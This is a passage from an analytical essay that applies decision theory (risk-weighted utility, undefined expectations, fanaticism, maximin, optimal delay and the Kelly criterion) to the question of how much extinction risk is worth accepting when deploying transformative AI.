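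Pettigrew rejects expected value in favour of the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, which lets cautious people give more weight to worse outcomes. The rule replaces the probability p of getting at least a certain amount of value with a lower number, such as p^1.5. Someone who uses this exponent would value a coin flip between 100 and nothing the same as a guaranteed amount of about 35. This caution applies to probabilities and is separate from gamma.

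With an exponent of 1.5, the 1-in-a-million chance of a happy future has a weight of only 1 in a billion. A tiny addition to a probability p counts for 1.5 · √p times its size, so the three units added to the happy future count for 0.0045. The one unit added to the miserable future reduces the near-certainty of avoiding the worst, so it counts for 1.5. The donor should therefore prefer doing nothing to funding a happy future, and prefer hastening a peaceful extinction to doing nothing. With Pettigrew's numbers, an exponent of about 1.08 is enough to turn the donor against the happy-future charity. That is much milder caution, equivalent to valuing the coin flip the same as a guaranteed 47.

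The same caution favours extinction only when a worse outcome is possible. Otherwise, it lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction. For an AI that would double the value of the future, an exponent of 1.5 lowers that limit from 50% to 37%.

One reply is that a happy future contains goods, such as art and science, that have no equally bad counterpart in a miserable one. Pettigrew considers this but finds such adjustments a little ad hoc. They would also have to be large, since at an exponent of 1.5 the donor would prefer the happy-future charity to doing nothing only if the happy future were more than 300 times as good as the miserable one is bad.

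Another reply is to reject Buchak's rule. Suppose a cautious person faces two choices, each between a guaranteed 49 and a gamble that pays 100 or nothing, and exactly one of the gambles will pay. The person prefers the guarantee in each choice taken separately, but the two guarantees total 98, while the two gambles are certain to total 100. Pettigrew answers that someone who knows they will face both choices can plan to take both gambles.

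Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make a more practical objection. Even if avoiding lasting misery matters most, extinction isn't necessarily the best way to prevent it. People could work directly against the likely causes of such misery, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. If two actions reduce the chance of misery equally, one that makes good futures more likely is better than one that makes extinction more likely, however cautious one is. They add that humanity is very unlikely to end itself voluntarily, so attempts to hasten extinction would probably involve violence that could make a miserable future more likely.

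They also dispute Pettigrew's stronger claim, that even a bold donor should choose cautiously because many of the people the choice affects are cautious. Choices about the distant future affect who will be born, and so how cautious those people will be. In one of their examples, a parent can have a child now, who would face a gamble and grow up cautious, or a different child later, who would have a safe life and grow up bold. Whichever child is born would have favoured the other option, so the parent can't follow Pettigrew's rule.

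In the later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew remains agnostic about what to conclude and expects many readers to take his result as a sign that one of the premises is wrong. The result depends on his assumption that working for a happy future makes a miserable one more likely. If a project made lasting misery less likely, even a very cautious donor would have a strong reason to support it. A cautious planner therefore needs to know whether AI would raise or lower the chance of lasting misery, and there is even less evidence about that than about extinction.

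## How can one choose when expected value is infinite or undefined?

Pettigrew's donor can compare the charities because every future in the example has a finite value. Some of Growiec and Prettner's cases don't allow such a comparison. With gamma at 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2% a year, total welfare is infinite with or without an AI takeover, so they label the highest tolerable risk of extinction "not defined".

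### Two infinite totals

At a gamma of 0.7, a 1% rise in consumption adds roughly 0.3% to a year's welfare. Ordinary growth of 1.75% a year therefore raises welfare by about 0.5% a year. This exceeds a discount rate of 0.2%, so the sum of welfare over all future years is infinite. With 30% growth after a takeover, welfare rises by about 9% a year, but the sum is still infinite. Multiplying it by a 10% or a 0.001% chance of survival leaves it infinite.

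One way to compare the two options is to add up the welfare from each up to some date, see which total is higher, and then repeat with later dates. Growth economists call this an overtaking criterion, and it favours an option whose total eventually becomes higher and stays higher. The table shows, for each date, the highest risk of immediate extinction at which total welfare with AI matches total welfare without it. It assumes that people now consume 47,000 times what they need to survive, as Growiec and Prettner's results imply.

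| Years counted | Highest risk at which AI is level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 63% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 75 | 99% |
| 100 | 99.85% |
| 200 | 99.99994% |

The ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with AI halves roughly every eight years, so it eventually falls below any nonzero chance of survival. AI is therefore the better choice at any extinction risk below 1. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival would be enough after about 360 years. Growiec and Prettner reach the same conclusion at a discount rate of 1%, where total welfare is infinite only with AI and their planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

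The verdict reverses if extinction is certain. Growiec and Prettner's planner would reject a takeover that brought a million years of 30% growth followed by guaranteed extinction, because its total value would be finite, while that of ordinary growth would be infinite. On the overtaking criterion, ordinary growth would catch up after about 27 million years. But the same planner should accept the takeover if humanity had a one-in-a-trillion chance of escaping extinction.

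Both verdicts depend on growth that never stops. After 200 years of 30% annual growth, people would consume about 10^26 times as much as today. If consumption could rise at most a millionfold on either path, both totals would be finite and the cutoff would be 65%. With a thousandfold limit, it would be 33%. A planner who rejects endless growth therefore gets an ordinary answer, but would still accept a very high risk.

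### The Pasadena game

An expected value can also fail to exist when nothing in the problem goes on forever. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, described a game in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the payoff is 2^n/n units of value, which the player wins if n is odd and loses if n is even. So the player has a 1-in-2 chance of winning 2, a 1-in-4 chance of losing 2, a 1-in-8 chance of winning 8/3, a 1-in-16 chance of losing 4, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

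1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order, the running total approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If two gains come before each loss, as in 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4, the total approaches 1.04. If two losses follow each gain, it approaches 0.35. Reordering the terms can produce any total, including plus or minus infinity.

Nover and Hájek argue that even the order of the tosses has no special status. In their example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the organisers write each possible payoff on a card, drop the cards, and pick them up in a different order. The game hasn't changed, so its value shouldn't either. A planner listing AI's possible outcomes has even less reason to prefer one order, since the list could be ordered by date, size or probability.

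Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, give the exact condition for this failure. The total is the same in every order if either the sum of the gains or the sum of the losses is finite, but there is no total if both are infinite. The older St. Petersburg game, which pays 2^n, has infinite gains and no losses, so its value is a plain infinity, which ranks above every finite amount. The Pasadena game can't be ranked against anything, even as equal to itself. Growiec and Prettner's "not defined" case consists of two plain infinities, which is why counting year by year could separate them.

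### Two heavy tails and the far future

Two heavy tails in welfare can make expected value undefined, as the alternating payoffs do in the Pasadena game. If the chance of a gain above x and the chance of a loss above x both fall as a power law with an index of 1 or less, the expected gain and the expected loss are both infinite, as they were for log utility with a single past observation. Counting death as zero removes the problem for people alive today, but it returns if some futures are worse than extinction and there is no limit on how many people could live in them.

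In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that we may really face such a distribution. He asks what could happen beyond the point where we can make any specific predictions. Suppose civilisation spreads to many places, and the expansion of the universe carries them so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each settlement has some chance of dying out and at least as high a chance of founding another. The total number of years that settlements last then has a very heavy tail. If those years could be good or bad on average, their total value has very heavy tails in both directions. Wilkinson approximates the distribution of this value with one he calls the Aquila game, which has a tail index of one-half on each side.

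The model is speculative, as Wilkinson says, but it doesn't have to be likely to matter, because any chance of a gamble with undefined expected value makes the whole option's expected value undefined. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson illustrated this with a choice between pizza and Chinese food, which expected value can't settle if either dinner has the slightest chance of leading to a Pasadena game. On this view, the choice about AI would be in the same position as the choice of dinner.

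Someone could reply that physics limits how far civilisation can spread. Moorhouse and MacAskill's 20 billion reachable galaxies, for example, would cap the number of settlements. Wilkinson answers that this limit may be real, but we don't know that it is, so we should give unlimited settlement some probability. His argument therefore depends on never setting such a probability to exactly zero. He concedes that one may reasonably assign zero probability to the Pasadena game itself, and a reader could do the same for unlimited settlement. That would remove the difficulty, but only by relying on a judgement that no observation could confirm.

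The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed accepting that the Pasadena game has no value, and argued that the decision whether to play it is "ill-posed". Hájek and Nover (2006) rejected this in *Perplexing expectations*. The stakes are higher for AI than for an imaginary game, because societies will either deploy AI or not, even if the theory can't guide their choice.

### Cutting off both tails

The quickest repair is to ignore outcomes beyond some limit. Suppose that AI has a 0.1/x chance of a gain larger than x, for any x above 1, and the same chance of a loss larger than x. If U is the upper limit and L the lower one, the average is

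0.1 · log U − 0.1 · log L = 0.1 · log(U/L)

If the upper and lower limits are equally far from zero, the average is zero. If the upper limit is a thousand times as far out as the lower one, the average is +0.69, and if the lower limit is a thousand times as far out, it is −0.69. A careful modeller could defend equal limits as neutral, but whether limits are equal depends on where zero lies and how one measures happiness against suffering, and both are disputed.

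The average is even more sensitive to the limits in the Aquila game. With a tail index of one-half and chances of 0.1/√x, the average is 0.1 · (√U − √L). If the upper limit U is 10% higher than the lower limit L, the average is about 5 when L is a million and about 4,900 when L is a trillion.

### Comparing options directly

Colyvan also suggested a way to compare two options without calculating the expected value of either. The method takes the difference between their values in each possible state of the world, then averages those differences. If a second St. Petersburg game always pays one unit more than the first, the average difference is 1, so the second is better even though both have infinite expected value.

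This rule works well for modest uses of AI. If a diagnostic system saves a life and leaves the distant future as it was, the future's enormous, uncertain value cancels out and only the value of that life remains. Transformative AI is different because it may change or end that future. In the states where it kills everyone, the difference is the entire value of what would have followed, and if that value has two heavy tails, so does the difference. The philosopher Martin Peterson found a similar gap in the rule. Suppose two gambles offer different chances of playing the St. Petersburg game as a bonus. The one with the higher chance is obviously better, but the calculation becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Raising humanity's chance of reaching a future of unlimited value poses the same problem.

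Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, looks instead at what happens when someone plays a game many times. For a large enough number of plays, fixed in advance, the average payoff of the Pasadena game is almost certain to be close to 0.69. A player who pays slightly more than that each time will very probably lose overall, and one who pays slightly less will very probably win. Easwaran suggests using this long-run average, or "weak expectation", as the value of a single play.

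The average settles down only if x multiplied by the chance of a gain or loss larger than x shrinks to zero as x grows. The averages with both tails cut off at x must also approach a fixed number. In the Pasadena game, the product is 1/n at the nth payoff, so it shrinks, though slowly. For a power law, it is proportional to x^(1 − α), which shrinks only if alpha is above 1, when ordinary expected value already exists. So for the kind of tails that economists fit to growth or catastrophe, the long-run average gives no answer where expected value fails. When alpha is 1, the average of a thousand plays is typically as scattered as a single play, and in the Aquila game it is roughly a thousand times as scattered.

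It is also unclear why a long run should matter for something that happens once. *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (Alexander, 2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation may be a very poor guide to the value of an individual play. The objection is especially strong here, because a civilisation that loses its first play can't play again.

Wilkinson agrees that many existing proposals fail on distributions like the Aquila game. He argues that a stronger extension of expected value can still rank such distributions, so a person who adds up value impartially and is neutral about risk can keep both commitments. Applying any such extension to AI would require estimating how the two tails compare. Wilkinson thinks preventing extinction makes things better if good far futures are more likely than equally bad ones, and worse if the bad ones are more likely.

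### Dominance against a noisy background

Stochastic dominance compares options without using averages. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Hardly anyone would choose a dominated option. But the rule alone can't settle the choice about AI, because AI raises the chance of enormous wealth and lowers the chance that people survive.

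The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Exceeding Expectations* (2020), argued that the rule becomes much stronger when people are also uncertain about value that their choice doesn't affect, such as how well other civilisations are doing. A simple model shows why. Let AI bring a gain G with probability 1 − δ and a loss L with probability δ. Let the background value vary independently, with exponential tails and a typical spread of s. AI then dominates if

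(1 − δ)/δ ≥ (e^(L/s) − 1) / (1 − e^(−G/s))

For unlimited riches at a gamma of 2, G is 1, L is 6 and the expected-value cutoff is 14.3%. The cutoff for dominance depends on the spread as follows.

| Background spread (s) | Highest risk at which AI dominates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 6 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 13.9% |

If the background uncertainty is wide enough, a loss of 6 units is a small shift in the total, and only the gamble's average matters, not its shape. A planner can therefore reach nearly the same cutoff as expected value without assuming that averages should decide the choice.

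In this model, even an infinite gain G makes AI dominant only up to a risk of e^(−L/s), which is 37% when the loss equals the spread and about 1 in 22,000 when it is ten times the spread. Above that level, the rule neither supports nor rules out AI. This limit is likely to matter for extinction, because the loss could be humanity's whole future and very little of the uncertainty about that future is independent of the choice. Dominance is more useful to someone who thinks the universe is full of other civilisations than to someone who thinks we are alone.

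### Ignoring small chances

In 1777 the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed treating sufficiently improbable outcomes as impossible. He set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 ignores the roughly equal chance that he will die within the next day. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk is 38 times that threshold, so by his rule they would have to take the risk seriously. LeCun, whose estimate is below 0.01%, could ignore it.

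However, the result depends on how one describes the outcomes. Suppose there are 100 separate ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The total risk is 0.5%, but a planner who considers them one at a time ignores them all. The planner could also end up ignoring a miracle cure if the ways of reaching it were divided as finely. The philosopher Nicholas Smith has defended a more careful version in which the threshold varies from decision to decision. He argues that nobody can be required to be infinitely precise. At best, this shows that people are allowed to ignore tiny probabilities, not that they must, so one rational planner could deploy AI for a remote chance of paradise while another refused.

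Buchak's rule for cautious people also gives less weight to small chances, but only to chances of something good. In the earlier example, gains and losses above x each have a probability of 0.1/x. With the exponent of 1.5 that Pettigrew uses, the upper tail becomes thin enough to have a finite value. The rule gives the lower tail about 1.5 times its normal weight, so the weighted losses are still infinite, and the overall value changes from undefined to minus infinity. If deploying AI and refusing it both leave some chance of such a future, both are worth minus infinity and the cautious planner still can't rank them.

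### Compressing the scale of value

Another approach leaves the probabilities alone and gives less weight to each extra unit of value the further it is from zero. Wilkinson discusses this without endorsing it, and suggests taking the square root of gains and of losses. That isn't quite enough for his own Aquila game, because a square root doubles the tail index from one-half to 1, at which the sums of gains and of losses are both still infinite. A cube root works, because it raises the index to 1.5. But the cube root would fail for a future with a tail index of 0.3, and any unbounded scale fails for some sufficiently heavy tail.

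A utility scale with a floor and a ceiling always gives a finite expected value. The economist Kenneth Arrow recommended one for this reason, and the usual axioms of expected utility support him. One of them, continuity, requires that when someone ranks three outcomes, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the worst is extinction, the middle is life as it is and the best is a singularity. A planner who would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty for the singularity violates the axiom, because the planner prefers every such gamble to ordinary life.

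Nover and Hájek reject the appeal to bounded utility, and the axiom doesn't show where the limits should be. The evidence from wages and surveys couldn't establish a ceiling on one person's welfare, and there is no evidence for a ceiling on the value of all history. A planner who adopts a ceiling has a rule that always gives an answer, but the choice of ceiling largely determines that answer.

### Should tiny chances of vast value decide?

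Philosophers call a view fanatical if it implies that one should give up any guaranteed good for any chance above zero of a large enough good. Maximizing expected value is fanatical when value has no upper limit, and so is the planner who would deploy AI with a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival.

Most people find this absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to avoid. Someone with a guaranteed good future might be offered a trade that multiplies its value by a million but lowers the chance of getting it by 1%, from 100% to 99%. That seems worth taking. The same trade can then be offered repeatedly, each time lowering the remaining chance by 1%. After 1,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000. If every trade was an improvement, and "better than" carries over from each step to the next, the final gamble is better than the guaranteed future.

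Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every response to such a sequence has a serious drawback. Accepting all the trades is reckless. Refusing one of them is timid, because it gives up a vast improvement to avoid a slight reduction in probability. Denying that preferences must be transitive allows someone to prefer each step to the last and yet prefer the start to the end. Jones's planner with a gamma of 2 is timid. At 100 times today's average consumption, this planner would not accept a 0.2% risk of extinction even in exchange for infinite wealth.

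In an earlier paper, *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Wilkinson argued that recklessness is the least bad choice. One of his reasons is that the alternatives can make our decisions depend on unrelated events. If a planner puts a ceiling on the total value of the universe, for instance, the acceptable risk from AI might depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their happiness affects how close the total already is to the ceiling. A ceiling on each person's welfare avoids this problem but doesn't prevent fanaticism about the number of people.

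Fanaticism is also close to useless for deciding whether to deploy AI when both tails are heavy. The remote chance that AI leads to unimaginable happiness is a reason to deploy it, and the remote chance that it leads to unimaginable misery is a reason not to. A fanatic's choice depends entirely on which of these outweighs the other, and at probabilities of one in a trillion nobody has any evidence about that. This doesn't refute fanaticism as a view about what is better, but a planner who gets a confident answer from it has probably left out one of the tails.

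The serious arguments about AI don't depend on probabilities that small. Jones's cutoffs weigh a risk of a few percent or more against gains that are likely if humanity survives. Someone who rejects all reasoning about one-in-a-trillion chances still has to decide whether a 5% risk of extinction is worth taking.

### Planning for the worst

A planner who distrusts all these probabilities might use the maximin rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If AI could cause extinction and refusing it could not, a planner following this rule would reject AI. Strong versions of the precautionary principle, which call for opposing a new technology until its makers show that it can't cause a catastrophe, lead to similar conclusions.

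Maximin avoids adding up an infinite series, but only by ignoring the upper tail. It gives the same answer whether AI would raise incomes by 1% or give everyone a thousand healthy years, and whether the risk is one in ten or one in a trillion. Applied consistently, it may not even favour caution. Humanity could also die out without AI, from an engineered pandemic or an asteroid, so the worst outcome is the same either way and maximin ranks the two options equally. It supports a ban only if one counts remote dangers from AI while ignoring remote dangers from its absence. The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar point about precaution in 2002, when he noted that one can always imagine a catastrophe that the precaution itself would cause.

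In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that the maximin rule may make sense when officials can't assign probabilities and the worst cases are terrible. But he warns against using it where a technology might bring a "miracle", an unlikely but extraordinarily large benefit, and suggests that miracles may be the mirror image of worst cases. If a 1% chance of disaster deserves attention, so does a 1% chance of ending most disease.

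Under a compromise proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, the planner multiplies the best outcome by a number between 0 and 1 that measures optimism, multiplies the worst by one minus that number, and adds the two. With gamma at 2, the planner should deploy AI only if the weight on the best outcome is above 6/7, or 86%, which is today's welfare divided by the ceiling on welfare. With log utility and no limit on growth, any weight above zero is enough to justify deployment. The rule treats the two tails evenly, but the planner still has to say how good life could become.

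Sunstein's symmetry is persuasive as a claim about probabilities, but it gives no reason to think that the miracle and the disaster are equally large. With gamma at 2, the loss is six times the gain, so equal chances of each would count heavily against AI. A planner can defend giving the lower tail more weight by arguing that the loss is bigger, a claim that others can dispute and revise. A rule that ignores the gain can't be defended this way, because it doesn't compare the loss with the gain.

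## Does irreversibility break the symmetry between the tails?

A better argument for caution than planning for the worst is that AI's benefits matter but can wait. A society that doesn't deploy AI this year can usually still choose whether to deploy it next year. If it deploys AI and goes extinct, it has no further choices, because extinction is what probability theory calls an absorbing state, which a process can enter but never leave.

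The earlier cutoffs already account for part of the effect of irreversibility. Extinction eliminates all of W₀, which covers every future year that people would otherwise have lived, and the loss is that large only because it is permanent. If the choice is between deploying AI now and never deploying it, an extra penalty for irreversibility would count the same loss twice. But the cutoffs omit the option of deploying AI later, when it may be safer.

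The asymmetry is also weaker than it looks, because delay can cause permanent losses and a good outcome may itself be permanent. The 170,000 people who die each day of a delay can't benefit from AI that arrives later. Other extinction risks also continue in the meantime. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that superintelligence could reduce most of them, so delaying it tends to lower the total risk of extinction only if the risk from AI is high compared with the rest. If AI stopped ageing and protected humanity from other catastrophes, that state might be almost as hard to reverse as extinction, and people who waited too long could miss it permanently.

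A delay can also last longer than planned. Bostrom worries that a brief pause could become a permanent ban. The people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons for delay might have replaced them. Even an uncertain restriction can discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law would be extended.

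### How long to wait

Suppose that waiting loses a share r of the prize each year, because people die or some other catastrophe strikes. Meanwhile, safety research lowers the extinction risk, p, by a proportion k each year. As a share of the prize, launching after t years has an expected value of

e^(−rt) · (1 − p)

Another year of waiting raises the chance of survival by k · p. It costs r · (1 − p), because the lost share matters only if the launch would have succeeded. The planner should wait while the gain is larger than the cost, and launch when

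k · p = r · (1 − p), which means p = r / (r + k)

If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the first year of waiting adds about two percentage points to the chance of survival. With r at 1%, that year's delay loses only 0.8% of the prize. After about eight years the risk is down to 9%, and the gain and loss from waiting another year are both about 0.9% of the prize. By waiting until then, the planner raises the expected value from 80% of the prize to 84%.

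The answer depends heavily on r. In the table, k is 10% throughout.

| Yearly loss from waiting (r) | Risk at launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 39 years |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 17 years |
| 2.5% | 20% | None | 9 years |

The top row might describe a planner who cares mostly about humanity's distant future and sees a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI. The bottom row might describe people who want to be alive for the launch and have a 2.5% chance of dying each year. The planner and these people could agree about the danger of AI and the pace of safety research, and still want launch dates 30 years apart.

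This rule assumes that life before launch adds little to the total. That is reasonable if the prize is a thousand extra years of life, but not if AI would make an already good life slightly better. If W₀ is the value of never launching and W₁ the value of a successful launch, and both keep the same ratio during the wait, the planner should launch when

p = (1 − W₀/W₁) · r / (r + k)

The first factor is the extinction cutoff for a choice between now and never. The option of waiting multiplies that cutoff by r/(r + k), which measures how far irreversibility breaks the symmetry. The multiplier is one-eleventh when r is 1% and k is 10%. With gamma at 2 and incomes otherwise flat, for example, unlimited riches justify a risk of up to 14.3% if the choice is now or never. When the planner can wait, a discount rate of 2% a year and a risk that falls by 10% a year lower the highest acceptable risk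 to 2.4%. If the risk started at 20%, the planner would wait 21 years.

### Bostrom's timetable

Bostrom solves the same problem for people alive today. He keeps the 2.5% yearly death rate before launch and the 1,400-year life expectancy after it. These are the best delays when all years of life count equally.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
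|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch. When progress is slow, r/(r + k) is close to 1, so the acceptable risk is nearly as high as Bostrom's 97% limit for a choice between launching now and never launching, and most starting risks are already below it. When progress is very fast, the acceptable risk is low, but researchers reach it soon. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 90% a year, the planner waits less than two years and launches at 1%. If it instead falls by 1% a year, the planner waits 14 years and launches at 69%.

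The 2.5% death rate strongly affects these delays, and it doesn't match Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day. That count comes to about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion, while a rate of 2.5% would mean more than 200 million. Bostrom's rate is so high because he assumes the same yearly risk at every age. Most people's deaths are decades away, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies.

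With a death rate of 0.76%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of eight months. The people alive today will grow older during the wait, so an average death rate of 1% may be fairer, and the best delay would then be nearly nine years. These delays would lower the risk at launch to between 6% and 8%, compared with 19% in the original model. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually modest depends heavily on a simplification that makes waiting look deadlier than it is.

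Discounting also increases the wait. In the original example, a 3% rate lengthens the delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after launch is twice as good as life now, the delay disappears. A large enough improvement in quality of life reverses the effect of discounting, since impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

Bostrom also lets the pace of safety research change over time. Before the final system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. In one scenario the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

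Those pauses end exactly when one of the assumed stages ends, so they depend on where Bostrom drew the boundaries, and nobody has measured the pace of safety research in any of the stages. But he still seems right that a year of delay is worth more when researchers have the actual system to work on. When the planner can also speed up development, it is often best to reach that stage sooner and then pause, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

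### Waiting to learn

Time can reveal whether a system is dangerous, even if nobody makes it safer. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this benefit of waiting in 1974, in the case of development that permanently destroys a natural environment. A developer who waits can still build after learning what the land is worth, but can't restore the land once it has been built on.

How much such information is worth depends on what people already have. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI system is safe and a 20% chance that it would kill everyone, and that a year of testing would show which is true. On Jones's scale with gamma at 2, ordinary life is worth 6 a year and life with unlimited riches is worth 7. Launching at once is worth 0.8 · 7 = 5.6, which is less than 6, so the planner would refuse. Testing first, and launching only if the system is safe, is worth 0.8 ·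 7 + 0.2 · 6 = 6.8, minus a little for the delay, which is still better than never launching.

In Bostrom's model, the same test would lower the average lifespan. Launching at once gives an average of 0.8 · 1,400 = 1,120 years of life. Testing first raises the average to 1,128 years for people who survive the year, but 2.5% of people don't, so the overall average is about 1,100. At the actual death rate of 0.76%, the two options are almost equal. Forty years of ordinary life are too small a share of the total for the test to be worth much, unless researchers can use the results to repair the system.

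Bostrom's own calculation uses weaker tests, in which a system's probability of failing equals its current risk. The tests raise expected welfare by 0.06% to 3.6% across eight scenarios, sometimes by bringing the launch forward and sometimes by delaying it. He attributes the small gains mainly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this kind of learning for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. A new technology improves faster than the old one and can spread to every sector, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In their example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, which is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using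 the technology at that point can't switch back and suffer continuing damage of one to five times their output.

Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one. By Bayes' rule, an initial probability of 20% falls to 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A planner should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first, in the sectors where it could do least damage, and speed up later. In an example where the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one grows at 2.6% and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

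In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology can spread more slowly because the planner can wait and the possible damage grows as fast as the benefit. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that losing a few early years of benefits hardly matters. As growth approaches the planner's discount rate, the value of a future without a disaster approaches infinity, yet adoption falls almost to zero. If the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept nearly any risk for an infinite benefit, because that planner can't wait and extinction would destroy no more than the value of life without AI.

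The model fits extinction less well than it fits disinformation or unemployment. Acemoglu and Lensman measure harm in lost output and assume that a disaster does not affect sectors that haven't adopted the technology. But a system that could kill everyone might do so from a single data centre, so keeping AI out of most sectors would not protect them. The model also assumes that society learns at the same pace however few sectors use the technology. If the danger shows up only in use, people learn less by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that experiments in a few sectors might be worthwhile.

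### Gambling again and again

Deploying AI may be a series of decisions, because each new generation of systems could bring its own risk. If each generation carries an independent 5% risk of extinction, the chance of survival is 36% after twenty generations (0.95^20) and 0.6% after a hundred. In most repeated gambles, later wins can make up for earlier losses, but they can't make up for extinction because nobody is left to gamble again.

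This calculation assumes the risks are independent. Suppose instead there is a 5% chance that the whole method of building AI is fatally flawed, and that the first system would reveal the flaw. Anyone who survived the first launch would then be safe, and the chance of surviving all twenty would be 95%. The truth is probably in between. Surviving one launch is some evidence that the method is safe, but limited evidence if the next system is much more capable.

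Even an endless series of independent gambles is survivable if the risks shrink fast enough, as they did for the planner with gamma at 2 who faced repeated doublings of income. If the first risk is 5% and each later risk is half the previous one, the chance of surviving them all is about 90%.

One commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that if earlier generations had used his model, they would have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. With Bostrom's numbers, any chance of success above 3% would have made the gamble preferable to never taking it. This is mainly an objection to counting only existing people, since each generation would have given no weight to everyone born later. But because extinction is permanent, it would also have prevented later generations from making the choice with better information and perhaps safer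 options.

### Never bet everything

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake on a series of favourable bets. His rule, the Kelly criterion, is to stake the fraction of wealth that gives the highest expected logarithm of wealth. For an even-money bet with a 95% chance of winning, that fraction is 90%. A gambler who stakes 90% each round and wins 19 of 20 rounds turns $1 into about $20,000.

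A gambler who stakes everything each time has a 36% chance of ending with about $1 million and a 64% chance of ending with nothing. The average result is $376,000, compared with $142,000 for Kelly's strategy, but anyone who keeps betting this way will almost certainly go broke. People often argue that deploying AI that could kill everyone also means staking everything, and that one should never do that, however good the odds.

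The permanence of extinction is not enough to support that conclusion. Kelly's gambler never stakes everything because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no possible winnings can make up for any chance of ruin. Jones's planner also has log utility but accepts a 1-in-3 risk of extinction, because Jones sets the utility of death at zero. Ruin is permanent in both cases, and the choices differ only because of how bad each model assumes ruin to be, which its permanence does not determine.

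Kelly's rule has another defence that doesn't rely on log utility. Over a long enough series of bets, someone who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes some other fraction. But this defence requires many similar bets, and if a successful launch removed later dangers, there might be only one bet. Even in a long series, it isn't obvious why a planner should prefer being ahead in nearly every case to having a higher average.

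The rule also works best when the gambler can choose the size of the stake. If the only choice is all or nothing, it rejects a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction as firmly as a one-in-two risk. Refusing AI also leaves some risk of extinction, so both options have a value of minus infinity and the rule can't rank them. Kelly's reasoning is more useful as an argument for splitting a large gamble into smaller ones whenever each loss would be survivable.

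### When waiting becomes never

If the risk isn't falling, k is zero and r/(r + k) equals 1. The planner gains nothing by waiting, so the choice is again between launching now and never launching, with the same cutoffs as before. With no safety progress and no discounting, Bostrom's model favours launching immediately at a 95% risk and never launching at 99%. With 3% discounting, the cutoff is 44%, so the planner would never launch at a constant 50% risk.

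Never launching can also be the best choice if research can lower the risk only so far. Suppose research could lower it from 20% to 10% but no further. With gamma at 2, the cutoff for Jones's planner is 4.9% if AI would only bring 10% growth, so the planner should never launch. If AI would also halve death rates, the cutoff is 29%, so the planner should launch at some point.

If safety improves very slowly, the best delay can be so long that, for people who care only about their own chances, it amounts to never building AI. With 3% discounting and a 50% risk of catastrophe that falls by 0.1% a year, Bostrom's best delay is 142 years. Only about 3% of people alive today would survive that long even at his constant death rate, and in reality almost none would. A planner who cares about humanity over millions of years would still consider the delay short.

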